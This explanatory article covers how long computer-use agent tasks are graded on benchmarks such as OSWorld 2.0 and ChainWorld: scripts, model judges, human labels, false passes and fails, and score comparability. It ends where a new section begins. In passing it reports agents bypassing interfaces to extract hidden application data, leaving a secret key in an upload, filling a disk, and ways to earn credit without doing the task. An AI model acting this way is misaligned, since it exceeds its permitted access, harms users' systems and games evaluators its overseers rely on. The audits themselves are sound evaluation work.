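# Rule-based evaluators and human judgement in grading long computer-use agent tasks

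## Computer-use agents and the ways their work is graded

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's applications. It works from screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and often running code. Companies already sell such agents for office work. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed online forms, customer records and calendars among the chores the model can take over. To compare agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for grading each attempt. The published score is an average of those grades, so any grading mistake affects it.

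Most benchmarks use a rule-based evaluator, a script written for one task that applies fixed rules to score the final state of the computer or the agent's answer. Some have a person review a recording of the run. Increasingly, another AI model, called a model judge, grades the recording or the results. Each of these graders misses things that another would catch.

### One run: an expense claim

In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, XLANG Lab and its collaborators followed an agent through an expense claim. The user had attended a conference and given a talk at a university, and wanted the registration, flights and lodging reimbursed. The receipts were in an email inbox, and the charges were in an online bank account. The employer's reimbursement policy was open in a word processor. The user told the agent to take personal details from an earlier claim.

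*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of that benchmark, formally describes the loop in which an agent does such a task. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, then issues an action, such as a keyboard shortcut or a click at specific screen coordinates. The machine executes the action, and the agent receives the next screenshot. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it runs out of steps. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of screenshots, actions and messages. The final state is the files, records and settings that exist when the agent stops.

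The expense run took 493 steps across five applications. By step 9 the agent had reached the policy's account codes, which it needed for the form. It then went through the receipts. One, for a four-night stay, listed $1,846.00 for the room, a $260.61 fee, $247.38 in taxes and a total of $2,353.99, and the agent had to pick the total. At step 139 it opened the old claim to find an employee number that appeared nowhere else. It compared the amounts with the bank's records, wrote a short Python program that assembled the evidence into three documents, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim at step 492. The portal accepted the claim, but the location for the daily allowance was wrong and the attachments were missing a few images. The evaluator gave the run 0.76 out of 1.

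### What each grader would notice

Suppose three other things had happened in a similar run. The reimbursement currency was set to the wrong value in a collapsed panel of the form, and no screenshot showed it. The agent sent the hotel an email nobody had asked for while searching the inbox. It also attached the receipts as a single PDF, which the policy allowed, instead of three word-processor documents.

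OSWorld's grading scripts use a "getter" function to retrieve an item from the final state, such as a modified file, and an evaluator function to compare it with what the task requires. For the expense claim, a getter could fetch the submitted record from the portal's database, and the script would then catch the wrong currency even though it never appeared on screen. But a script catches only the errors someone wrote a check for. A script that reads only the claim would miss the stray email, which is in another application's sent folder. A script can also reject valid work, as it would with the PDF if it checked for three files of a given type.

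Benchmarks also differ in how much a grading script can check. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. WorkArena, a set of enterprise-software tasks, checks the relevant records and fields in the application. AssistantBench, which poses questions about the open web, matches the agent's answer against a reference answer, so its script cannot check what the agent did along the way.

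A person reviewing the recording would open the PDF, see the right receipts and accept them. They would also notice the stray email if they stayed attentive through several hundred screens. They would miss the currency, because the recording does not contain it. Researchers call a person's verdict a human label and, by convention, use it as the reference when they test other graders. The label can still be wrong, for example if the reviewer skimmed step 300.

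A model judge that reads the same recording has the same blind spot, and it often gets only part of the recording. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual protocol for WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, in which the judge gets the last 15 screenshots and the agent's final answer. For the expense run, this protocol would leave out more than 470 steps, very likely including the email. The evidence a judge receives can affect its verdict. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and gave two model judges only the text, one judge changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the other changed 13.

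Newer judges avoid the blind spot by interacting with the computer. *VeriCUA* (2026) notes that recorded observations can miss parts of the computer's state, and it describes verifiers that continue from where the agent stopped and inspect the computer before grading. Such a judge could expand the panel and read the currency. Cui and colleagues built a verifier like this, limited to read-only probes. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.9% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition of OSWorld.

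### Where these methods came from

Many early benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalised any other route to the same goal. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checked results instead, on 812 tasks in self-hosted copies of shopping, forum and software-development sites. An answer had to equal the reference, contain certain strings, or mean the same thing as the reference, as judged by GPT-4. Where a task changed something on a site, a program checked the page or record. Xie and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to the whole desktop, with 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks. Researchers used human graders where scripts were inadequate. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on 15 live websites, where only 22.3% of the tasks had answers stable enough to list in full, so people looked at every screenshot and action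 and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The study also tried an early model judge, GPT-4V, which agreed with the people on 75.3% of runs when it had one screenshot and on 85.3% when it had them all.

All three benchmarks have since changed. WebArena has an audited successor, WebArena-Verified, with checked reference answers and deterministic evaluators. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it in place of the original. Model judges now score some agents on WebVoyager and people score others, so the scores are hard to compare. When OSWorld launched, the best model scored 12.24% and people scored 72.36%. By August 2026 the leading system had reached 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Those tasks took people a median of about two minutes, and strong agents have little room left to improve on them. Interest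 has moved to long-horizon tasks, which take roughly a hundred to several hundred dependent steps, often across several applications.

### Why length makes grading harder

Longer tasks have more valid solutions. The agent in the expense run built its attachments with a Python program, but the claim would have been just as good if it had pasted screenshots into a word processor or printed the emails to files. Each choice leaves a slightly different final state, so whoever writes the grading script has to foresee them all or find a check that does not depend on the choice.

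Much of what matters is also not visible at the end of a run. Information moves from a web page to a file to a form, and the form doesn't show where a figure came from. Some information was never in plain view, like the employee number in the old claim. The right answer may also change partway through. In the expense task, an email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. A grader who missed that email will mark the run against the wrong answer.

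Finally, an agent that takes several hundred actions in a live inbox and a bank account has many chances to do something it should not. OSWorld 2.0 checks separately for such side effects, which do not necessarily affect the task score. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site as asked, but left a secret access key in it.

### Scores and wrong verdicts

Evaluators for long tasks divide the result into checkpoints, each a single condition with its own weight, such as "the airfare line carries the right account code". Benchmarks report binary completion, the partial score, or both. Binary completion is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average weighted share of checkpoints passed per task. The expense run counts as 0.76 toward the partial score and 0 toward binary completion.

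Partial scores and binary completion rates can differ widely, so a headline number for a long benchmark means little unless the reader knows which one it is. On Steel's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and a binary completion rate of 41.7% on the same set of attempts. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that evaluation, so these figures are not directly comparable with other entries.

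Binary completion also magnifies small faults in a script. If each checkpoint independently rejected valid work 1% of the time, a flawless run with 27 checkpoints, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, would fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. Its partial score would drop by only about one point on average. Real checkpoints are not independent and their error rates vary, so the 24% is an illustration rather than an estimate. But an error rate that is acceptable in a script for a two-minute task may be too high for a two-hour task with many more checkpoints.

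Wrong verdicts come in two directions, and Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld task by task, found plain examples of both:

- A **false fail** is a verdict of failure on a run that did the task. One instruction asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", and the script also demands a time of noon on both days, which the user never mentioned.
- A **false pass** is a verdict of success on a run that did not do the task. A user complains that the spreadsheet cells are too big and asks to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom went down, so an unreadable 10% passes.

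Many papers call these false negatives and false positives.

A broken task is one that nobody can complete as released. Dong and colleagues found one in OSWorld that asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. A verdict of failure on that task is correct in that the agent did not deliver, but it gives no information about the agent. Some instructions are too vague for any verdict to be reliable. Epoch AI's two reviewers could not agree whether a request to align a text box on a slide was too ambiguous to grade, since it could mean the box or the text inside it.

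All of this concerns the outcome grade, which measures whether the user's goal was reached. A process grade measures how well the agent carried out the steps. An agent that submits a perfect claim but emails the hotel for no reason might earn a good outcome grade and a poor process grade. An agent that does everything properly but can't submit the claim because the portal has crashed would get a poor outcome grade and a good process grade.

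### Measuring agreement between graders

To test a grader, researchers have it judge runs that people have also labelled. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), which presents a model judge that inspects the machine, includes a compact example with 100 runs:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: success | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Person: failure | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

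Judge and people agree on 94 runs of 100. That sounds excellent, but a judge that answered "failure" every time, without looking, would agree on 71. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says "success" and "failure". In the table, $p_e = 0.29 \times 0.23 + 0.71 \times 0.77 = 0.613$, so $\kappa = (0.94 - 0.613)/(1 - 0.613) = 0.84$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that always answers "failure" gets 0. If both graders put every run in the same class, $p_e$ equals 1 and kappa is undefined. This happened with the sampled Chrome tasks, where both graders marked every run a failure.

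Balanced accuracy treats the human labels as the truth and averages the judge's accuracy on successes and on failures:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{23}{29} + \frac{71}{71}\right) = 89.7\%$$

Always giving the same verdict scores 50%.

The table contains six false fails and no false passes, so the agent's success rate is 23% by the judge's verdicts and 29% by human judgement. Those six runs are 21% of the successful runs and 8% of the runs the judge marked as failures. Either percentage can be called an error rate, but an audit that samples only runs the judge marked as failures can estimate only the 8%.

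Kappa also depends on how often agents succeed. If half of the runs succeed, a grader that is right on 90% of true successes and 90% of true failures has a kappa of 0.80. If only one run in ten succeeds, as can easily happen on long tasks, its kappa falls to 0.59, while its balanced accuracy stays at 90%. Half of its "success" verdicts are then false passes, and it reports an 18% success rate for an agent whose real rate is 10%.

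Human annotators do not reach a kappa of 1 either. The three annotators in WebVoyager had a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two graders) of 0.70 before discussion. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), annotators graded both outcome and process before they saw any automatic verdict. Their kappa was 0.57 on outcomes. On process, it was 0.45 for a yes-or-no judgement and 0.36 when a detailed rubric score determined the verdict, so human process labels are a less consistent reference for testing a grader than outcome labels.

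## How rule-based evaluators are built for long tasks

OSWorld's zoom-out task, in which a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, is simple enough to follow from the setup file to the verdict. Every OSWorld task has a file in JSON, a structured text format. Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *ChainWorld*, extracted profiles from these files to build a second benchmark. The files hold the instruction, a snapshot of the virtual machine to start from, a set of setup actions and an evaluator. Xie and colleagues run every task through the same stages, which for the zoom task come to this:

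1. The setup actions put a spreadsheet on the machine and open it, heavily magnified.
2. The agent works until it stops. It can use a slider, a menu or a keyboard shortcut.
3. A post-processing step prepares the evidence. A spreadsheet file records a new zoom level only when the program saves it, so an agent that zooms out and stops would leave an unchanged file unless something saves it afterwards.
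4. The getter function retrieves the file from the virtual machine.
5. The evaluator function reads the zoom level and returns 1 if it is lower than at the start, and 0 otherwise.

A mistake at any of the last three stages gives a wrong verdict. If nothing saved the file, every agent that did the job but left it unsaved would wrongly fail. The comparison in the real task has no lower limit, so an unreadable 10% passes. Adding a limit takes one more rule, but the author must then decide where "a little" ends, and some reasonable answers will fail wherever the limit is set.

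The script checks only what the agent leaves behind, so it accepts any route to the right result. This is mostly a strength, but the script can correctly pass an agent that has shown little of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that agents can finish another 30% by substituting terminal commands and Python scripts for much of the intended clicking. The same review estimated that about 10% of tasks have errors serious enough to invalidate them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixing more than 300 issues, some of them in the evaluators, so even scripts for two-minute tasks needed a good deal of maintenance.

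Other benchmarks use the same pattern but check different evidence. WebArena can check answers, page content and the address of the page where the agent ended up. WorkArena checks records in the enterprise software, and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, checks the device's files, app databases and settings. Most of these tasks have one main result, which a script can check with a few comparisons.

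### OSWorld 2.0 and websites with readable state

No single file or record can show whether an agent has properly put together an expense claim from five applications. *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, contains 108 tasks of this kind. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median in the first OSWorld, and 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, against about 30 in the older benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a task only if its difficulty comes from steps that depend on one another, rather than from repetition or a combination of unrelated subtasks.

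A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. The same person usually created a task's idea, documents, setup and evaluation function, which is slow and costly. The team also asked a language model to propose tasks. It quickly produced many proposals, but they had unrealistic files, shallow workflows and scoring that didn't account for other valid solutions. Human authors also overlook valid solutions, and much of the benchmark's quality control is meant to address this.

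Live web services are difficult to use for these tasks because their layouts change, their bot defences block the agent, and nobody can reset an account's history between runs. XLANG Lab therefore rebuilt 31 services and hosts them itself. Gmail became MailHub, Slack became TeamChat and Oracle's expense system became ExpenseFlow. The lab changed the names partly so that an agent that closes a tab does not then open the real Gmail.

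Each site keeps its data in a JSON document tied to a browser cookie, so several agents can use the site at once without interfering with each other. The task setup writes the initial document and starts the site. The agent is supposed to work through the web pages, as a user would. When it stops, the evaluator reads the final document and any files the agent uploaded.

Self-hosting also lets the task change during the run. In ten tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive and change what the agent should do, so the evaluator has to check for the final requirements. In six tasks, the agent should notice that information is missing and ask the user for it. A language model simulates the user and answers only from facts the task author supplied.

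### Checkpoints, and the part left to a model

The evaluators have 27.25 checkpoints per task on average. They test the final state against all of them, in no fixed order, so an agent can enter the hotel before the flight or the other way round without losing points. Write $c_i$ for the result of checkpoint $i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and $w_i$ for its weight, with the weights in a task adding up to 1. The task's score is then

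$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i$$

The partial score averages $s$ over the tasks, and binary completion counts only the tasks with $s = 1$.

Most checkpoints compare files and records. Some requirements cannot be checked this way, such as whether an edited image meets a visual requirement or an email suits its context, so the evaluator asks a model judge yes-or-no questions about them. These questions account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. Before accepting a judge prompt, the team tested it on labelled examples of correct work and of wrong work that is easily mistaken for correct work.

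The team also compared four judges with human labels on 20 tasks, using three saved states from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints and became the official grading model. The other three agreed on 93.0% to 94.9%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, were sometimes stricter than the human annotators. The 98.5% figure is probably slightly too high, because the team used the same small sample to choose the best judge and to measure its agreement. But so little of the score depends on the judge that an error rate of a few percent barely changes the partial score.

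On a subset of the tasks, eight separate checks test for severe side effects such as corrupted documents, loosened administrator rights or a full disk. In one run, an agent saw that about 398 MB of disk space remained and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which left none. XLANG Lab also read 216 trajectories from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data on about 14%. An evaluator that checks only the final state gives the same score to a claim filed through the form and one written directly into the site's data.

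### Quality control in both directions

Every evaluator goes through three stages of testing. First, a coding agent writes unit tests, which are short programs that implement the scoring rubric and test the solutions the author expected. Next, two people independently do the whole task. They check that the instruction is solvable as written, that the rubric captures the intended outcome, and that the checkpoints cover the main workflow with balanced weights. Finally, several frontier agents attempt the task, and their trajectories reveal solutions the author had not thought of and gaps in the rubric. A disagreement at any stage sends the task back for revision, and the team removes tasks that stay infeasible or ambiguous.

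Alongside these stages, the team audits the evaluators for false passes and false fails. To find false passes, it looks for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, for example through browser storage or project metadata. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the evaluator checks only the waypoints, a driving route through the same points would pass. To find false fails, the team looks for acceptable work that scores too low, often because a rigid check or a model judge penalised a harmless difference in format. If the range of valid outputs is limited, the team loosens the comparison or hands the item to a judge. Otherwise it tightens the instruction or drops the task. These last two options keep the scores accurate but make the tasks less realistic, because real users don't word their instructions to suit a script.

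This is more checking than OSWorld's original scripts went through, but it reveals a false fail only when somebody takes the valid route that the script rejects. Suppose two people and five agents try a task, and one solver in twenty would take a particular valid route. The chance that none of the seven takes it is $0.95^7$, or about 70%. Later agents may also have habits that no tester had. GPT-5.5 uses 78% of its action budget for code, programming interfaces and direct file operations, against about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. A script's author who pictured someone clicking through menus may not have foreseen the states left by a model that edits files directly. If so, the remaining false fails will affect some models more than others.

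### Scale AI's objections to two tasks

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, a post from the data company Scale AI, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to two of the 108 evaluators. In task 010, the agent must go through a set of emails, pick out the real approval letter from similar-looking ones and compile a checklist covering ten files. They write that the evaluator makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a state-of-the-art model scored 0 on this task, while two weaker models scored 1. In task 018, the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. They write that an agent gets 0 for a minor variation in format or a small offset in time, the same score as if it had not tried.

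The complaint about task 010 concerns missing partial credit. If the strong model really did get one checklist item wrong, binary completion should be 0, and only the partial score misrepresents the run. The files that the three models produced are needed to check this, because strong models also make mistakes and the reversed ranking is not enough evidence. The complaint about task 018 is more serious because it concerns alleged false fails, which lower both scores. How serious it is depends on the wording of the request, since a meeting five minutes late is wrong if the user named a time but harmless if the user asked for "Thursday afternoon".

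Scale AI has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells training data and evaluation to AI developers. The post recommends Scale AI's own way of building verifiers as the remedy. XLANG Lab released the tasks, so outsiders can check both examples.

XLANG Lab's audit for false fails is meant to catch the sort of fault alleged in task 018, so either the audit missed it or the team considered the exact time and format part of the request. Human reviewers are also supposed to confirm that a task's checkpoints cover the main workflow with balanced weights, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that task 010 is graded on a single comparison. The benchmark's average of 27.25 checkpoints per task does not rule out a task with only one, however. When the team corrects a fault, it publishes a new version of the benchmark and leaves the old one unchanged. An August release had already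 changed tasks and grading when Scale AI published its post on 2 September, and Scale AI does not name the release it examined.

In the post, Shi and colleagues also recommend strict pass-or-fail gates on the core facts and graded points for everything else, which would suit long tasks whoever is right about these two. An expense claim with the wrong total would fail outright, while one with an image missing from an attachment would lose a few points. They based this recommendation partly on a corruption test of scripts that Scale AI itself had generated, where they found the opposite error, with bad work getting high scores.

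### Why one set of runs scores both 20.6% and 54.8%

The best agent at launch was Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking and permission to issue several actions at once. It completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks score 1 each, so they contribute 20.6 points to the partial score. The other 79.4% of tasks contribute the remaining 34.2 points, an average score of about 0.43 per task. The typical unfinished task was therefore well short of done, and the gap between the completion rate and the partial score does not come mainly from runs that failed only one check.

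If each checkpoint passed independently with probability 0.548, an agent would pass all 27 less than once in ten million tasks. For binary completion to reach 20.6% under independence, each checkpoint would need a pass rate of about 94%. Both observed rates are possible because passes cluster, with the agent getting everything right on some tasks and missing a lot on others. For instance, misreading one policy document can lead to errors on several lines of a form.

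The clustering differs between models, so the two metrics can rank them differently. With the same batching of actions, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% against 48.9%, but completed fewer tasks, 13.0% against 18.2%. More thinking can also move the metrics in opposite directions. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5% when its thinking went from medium to maximum, while its binary completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. That drop is a single task, so the extra thinking probably led to more partial progress but no more completed tasks.

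XLANG Lab read the trajectories and attributed most of the shortfall to the agents. The agents dropped constraints from the instruction, missed messages that arrived during the run, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification. They used under 7% of their action budget to recover from errors and repair them. Binary completion also fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But some of that decline could in principle come from the evaluators, because a script with more checkpoints has more chances to reject good work.

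### How small errors in a script compound

The earlier figure of 24% for 27 checkpoints is one case of a general formula. With an independent false-rejection rate of $e$ at each of $n$ checkpoints, a perfect run fails the binary test with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With $n = 27$ this gives:

| False rejections per checkpoint | Perfect runs that fail the binary test | Average loss in a perfect run's partial score |
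|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.1 points |
| 0.5% | 12.7% | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 23.8% | 1 point |
| 2% | 42.0% | 2 points |

To wrongly fail fewer than 5% of perfect runs, an evaluator would need each checkpoint to reject no more than about 0.19% of correct results, or roughly one in 500. A rate that low is hard even to measure on one task, because nobody has 500 correct runs of the task to test the checkpoint on.

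The figures in this table depend heavily on the assumption that checkpoints err independently. Without it, an error rate of 1% per checkpoint could mean that anywhere from 1% to 27% of perfect runs fail. The low end applies when all the checkpoints err on the same runs, and the high end when no two ever do. Independence gives 24%, close to the worst case.

The benchmark has about 2,940 checkpoints, so a 1% fault rate would mean about 29 faulty ones. If each is in a different task, a flawless agent fails 27% of the tasks, but if all 29 are in two badly written tasks, it fails under 2%. Real faults probably cluster to some extent, because one author writes a whole evaluator and a wrong reference file can spoil many checks. Running the agent again does not average these errors away, as it would with random noise, because ordinary script checks are deterministic and a faulty one rejects the same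 correct result every time.

The number of checkpoints also varies by task, and a task with only one contributes a loss of 1%, not 24%. Error rates vary by checkpoint too. A check that a file exists hardly ever rejects good work, but a check on the exact format of a date might do so often.

These figures are still useful for estimating how much script errors could affect scores. If we ignore false passes, which raise scores, a false-failure rate of 1% per checkpoint would mean that a reported binary completion rate of 20.6% corresponds to a true rate between 20.8% and 28.2%, or 27.0% if the errors are independent. That is a large correction to a headline score, but script errors would have to be far more common to be the main cause of the drop on long tasks. Even with 54 checkpoints, twice the average, independent errors at that rate would fail 42% of perfect runs, whereas the two models'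 completion rate on the longest tasks fell to zero.

### ChainWorld's reuse of short scripts

Writing a 27-checkpoint evaluator takes a lot of work, so it is tempting to build long tasks out of short ones that already have evaluation scripts. Siu and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, did this in ChainWorld, which links OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks each and keeps the original evaluators.

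Tasks joined at random would fail if, for example, one deleted a file the next one needed or the two started from different snapshots. ChainWorld therefore scores ordered pairs of tasks on whether the second can still run and be graded after the first. It excludes pairs with different snapshots and pairs in which the first task kills a process without restoring it. It penalizes, but does not exclude, pairs that are likely to interfere, such as two tasks that both change the browser's state. A search then assembles chains from the compatible pairs, and a further check validates the state of each whole chain. Finally, a model judge rejects chains that could not plausibly belong to one user's session, which removed 9 of 389. Of the 361 tasks in the pool, 189 ended up in at least one chain.

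The joined scripts run in two ways. In the single-turn version, the agent gets all the instructions at once, and every evaluator runs at the end. In the multi-turn version, the agent gets one instruction at a time, and the matching evaluator runs right after each turn. A chain counts as complete only if every evaluator passes.

| Model | Chains completed, single-turn | Chains completed, multi-turn | Tasks passed, single-turn | Tasks passed, multi-turn |
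|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

The gap between tasks passed and chains completed resembles the one in OSWorld 2.0 and arises from the same arithmetic. The gap between the single-turn and multi-turn versions is harder to interpret. Siu and colleagues point to the order in which the agent learns of the tasks and to how it may spend its steps. The timing of the grading also differs. In the multi-turn version, a later turn can damage a result that the script has already passed without affecting the grade, while in the single-turn version such damage counts. This difference could explain some of the apparent benefit of taking tasks one at a time.

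Reused scripts also carry over their faults. If 10% of the source tasks had invalid evaluators and ChainWorld had drawn tasks at random, 27% of three-task chains and 34% of four-task chains would contain at least one invalid evaluator. The real share could be lower because the draw was not random and OSWorld has had repairs, but the filters test whether tasks fit together, not whether each script is right. In a sample of 320 failed runs, a model judge classified 60% as near misses, where the agent had produced the right kind of file with a wrong value or format. Some of these may be valid work that an inflexible script rejected, but the category alone does not distinguish them from real errors.

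ChainWorld is an inexpensive test of whether an agent can handle several tasks in one session. It is a weaker test of long tasks in the sense OSWorld 2.0 uses, where a figure found at step 9 may determine what the agent should enter in a form at step 480.

### What the published scores measure

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen a lot since June 2026, but many of the higher figures that companies and news pages quote are partial scores. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on the subset of the August release that works without internet access. Steel, which tracks published results, lists a partial score of 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the same subset. It also lists a partial score of 73.0% for Simular's agent Sai, whose binary completion is 28.25%. Steel ranks systems by partial score, while Epoch AI charts binary completion, so the same agents have very different scores on the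 two sites.

In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a research and data partner of the benchmark, with 44.33% binary completion and a partial score of 77.67%. Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta came second with 39.25% and 69.56%. But Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort appears on that leaderboard twice, with no explanation of the difference, and other sources give further figures. One of them is the software company Vellum, quoting Anthropic's own table:

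| Where the Claude Opus 5 result appears | Partial score | Binary completion | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI's leaderboard, first entry | 77.67% | 44.33% | Maximum effort, batched actions |
| Snorkel AI's leaderboard, lower entry | 68.31% | 31.43% | The same; Steel lists it as Snorkel AI's own run |
| Vellum, from Anthropic's table | 75.4% | 39.6% | August release |
| Steel, from Anthropic | 70.6% | not given | Average of five runs, graded by Claude Opus 4.8 |
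| OpenAI | 70.2% | not given | Offline subset, run by the benchmark's authors |

One model's partial scores thus span more than nine points, and its binary completion rates span almost thirteen. Differences of that size separate neighbouring models on the leaderboard. *OSWorld 2.0* tells users to compare results only within one release, since each release fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, code and machine images. Published comparisons often mix releases, and sometimes evaluators too.

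The official setup uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the checkpoints that need a model. Anthropic's runs of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Steel. When XLANG Lab validated four judges, their agreement with people, weighted by points, ranged from 93.6% to 98.6%, with Sonnet 4.6 the highest. The checkpoints that need a model carry 11.53% of the score, so a five-percentage-point difference in agreement could change the partial score by roughly 0.6 points. The effect on binary completion could be larger, because one stricter judgement is enough to fail a task that passed every other check. Claude Opus 4.8 was not among the four judges, so the validation doesn't show the size or direction of its effect.

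*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the official tasks from the original June release but changed the harness, the software that organises a model's work. It ran Qwen 3.7-Plus in a new harness where one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third inspects the results. Binary completion rose from the official 2.8% to 8.3%, and the partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. The binary gain is only six tasks, from three to nine out of 108, so a handful of wrong verdicts would be enough to erase or double it.

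## Audits of runs that a rule-based evaluator failed

The error rates of 1% and 2% in the calculations above were assumptions. To find out how often scripts reject good work, researchers have people or models regrade runs that a script failed. This gives the share of failure verdicts that are wrong, which is different from the false-fail rate, the share of successful runs that the script rejects. Several audits look inconsistent if the two measures are confused.

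### 150 failures from five benchmarks

Dong and colleagues took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, sampling from each agent in turn so that no single agent dominated. Of these, 57 were runs by three agents on OSWorld-Verified, and 93 came from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent runs whose creators also found that rule-based scoring can miss successes.

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled all 150 runs from the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots, without seeing the other's labels. They classed each run as a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task, or unclear from the evidence, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. The two models differed on the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74, plus 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's.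 The final label for these 104 runs was the one both groups chose, or the result of a majority vote where they disagreed. The labels for the remaining 46 runs came only from the two models.

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Sixteen (10.7% of the 150) were false fails, and seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Genuine failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
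|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

One of WebArena's false fails was a task about recommendations among the top ten posts of a books forum. The agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the script failed it. On OSWorld-Verified, the scripts missed valid alternative solutions. AssistantBench had no false fails, but its tasks run on the open web, which caused other problems. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. A more resourceful agent might have found another way to search, so deciding whether the task was broken or the agent failed is partly a matter of judgement.

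The samples for individual benchmarks are small. The 95% interval for WebArena runs from about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. WorkArena's good result still makes sense, because its scripts look up specific values in database records, and such checks usually have fewer possible correct answers than free-text questions do.

The annotators also differed in how often they called a verdict wrong. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, Claude Sonnet found 8 wrong verdicts (7.7%), GPT-5.5 and one human group found 14 each (13.5%), and the other human group found 21 (20.2%). Kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups and between 0.19 and 0.32 between the human groups and the models. These figures probably understate agreement on ordinary runs, because the 104 include every run on which the models disagreed. This selection skews the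 sample less than it might seem to, because the models gave different verdicts on only 11 of the 150 runs, and their other disagreements were about the cause of a failure that both considered genuine. The audit is therefore good evidence that wrong failure verdicts are common, since every annotator found at least eight, but weaker evidence for any exact rate.

Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14 and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10, and the kappa between them fell from 0.71 to 0.60. Auditing text logs alone would therefore miss around two in five of the false fails that the same model finds with images, and would make the scripts look more accurate than they are.

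Most of the failures were genuine. Dong and colleagues traced 39.3% of these 122 failures to agents that did not check the results of their actions or react to them, and 35.2% to poor planning. Only 13.9% came from clicking the wrong thing, misusing a tool or losing information between steps. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The proportions are rough because the models agreed much less about causes than about verdicts, with a kappa of 0.41 for causes.

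### All the failures of one agent on OSWorld-Verified

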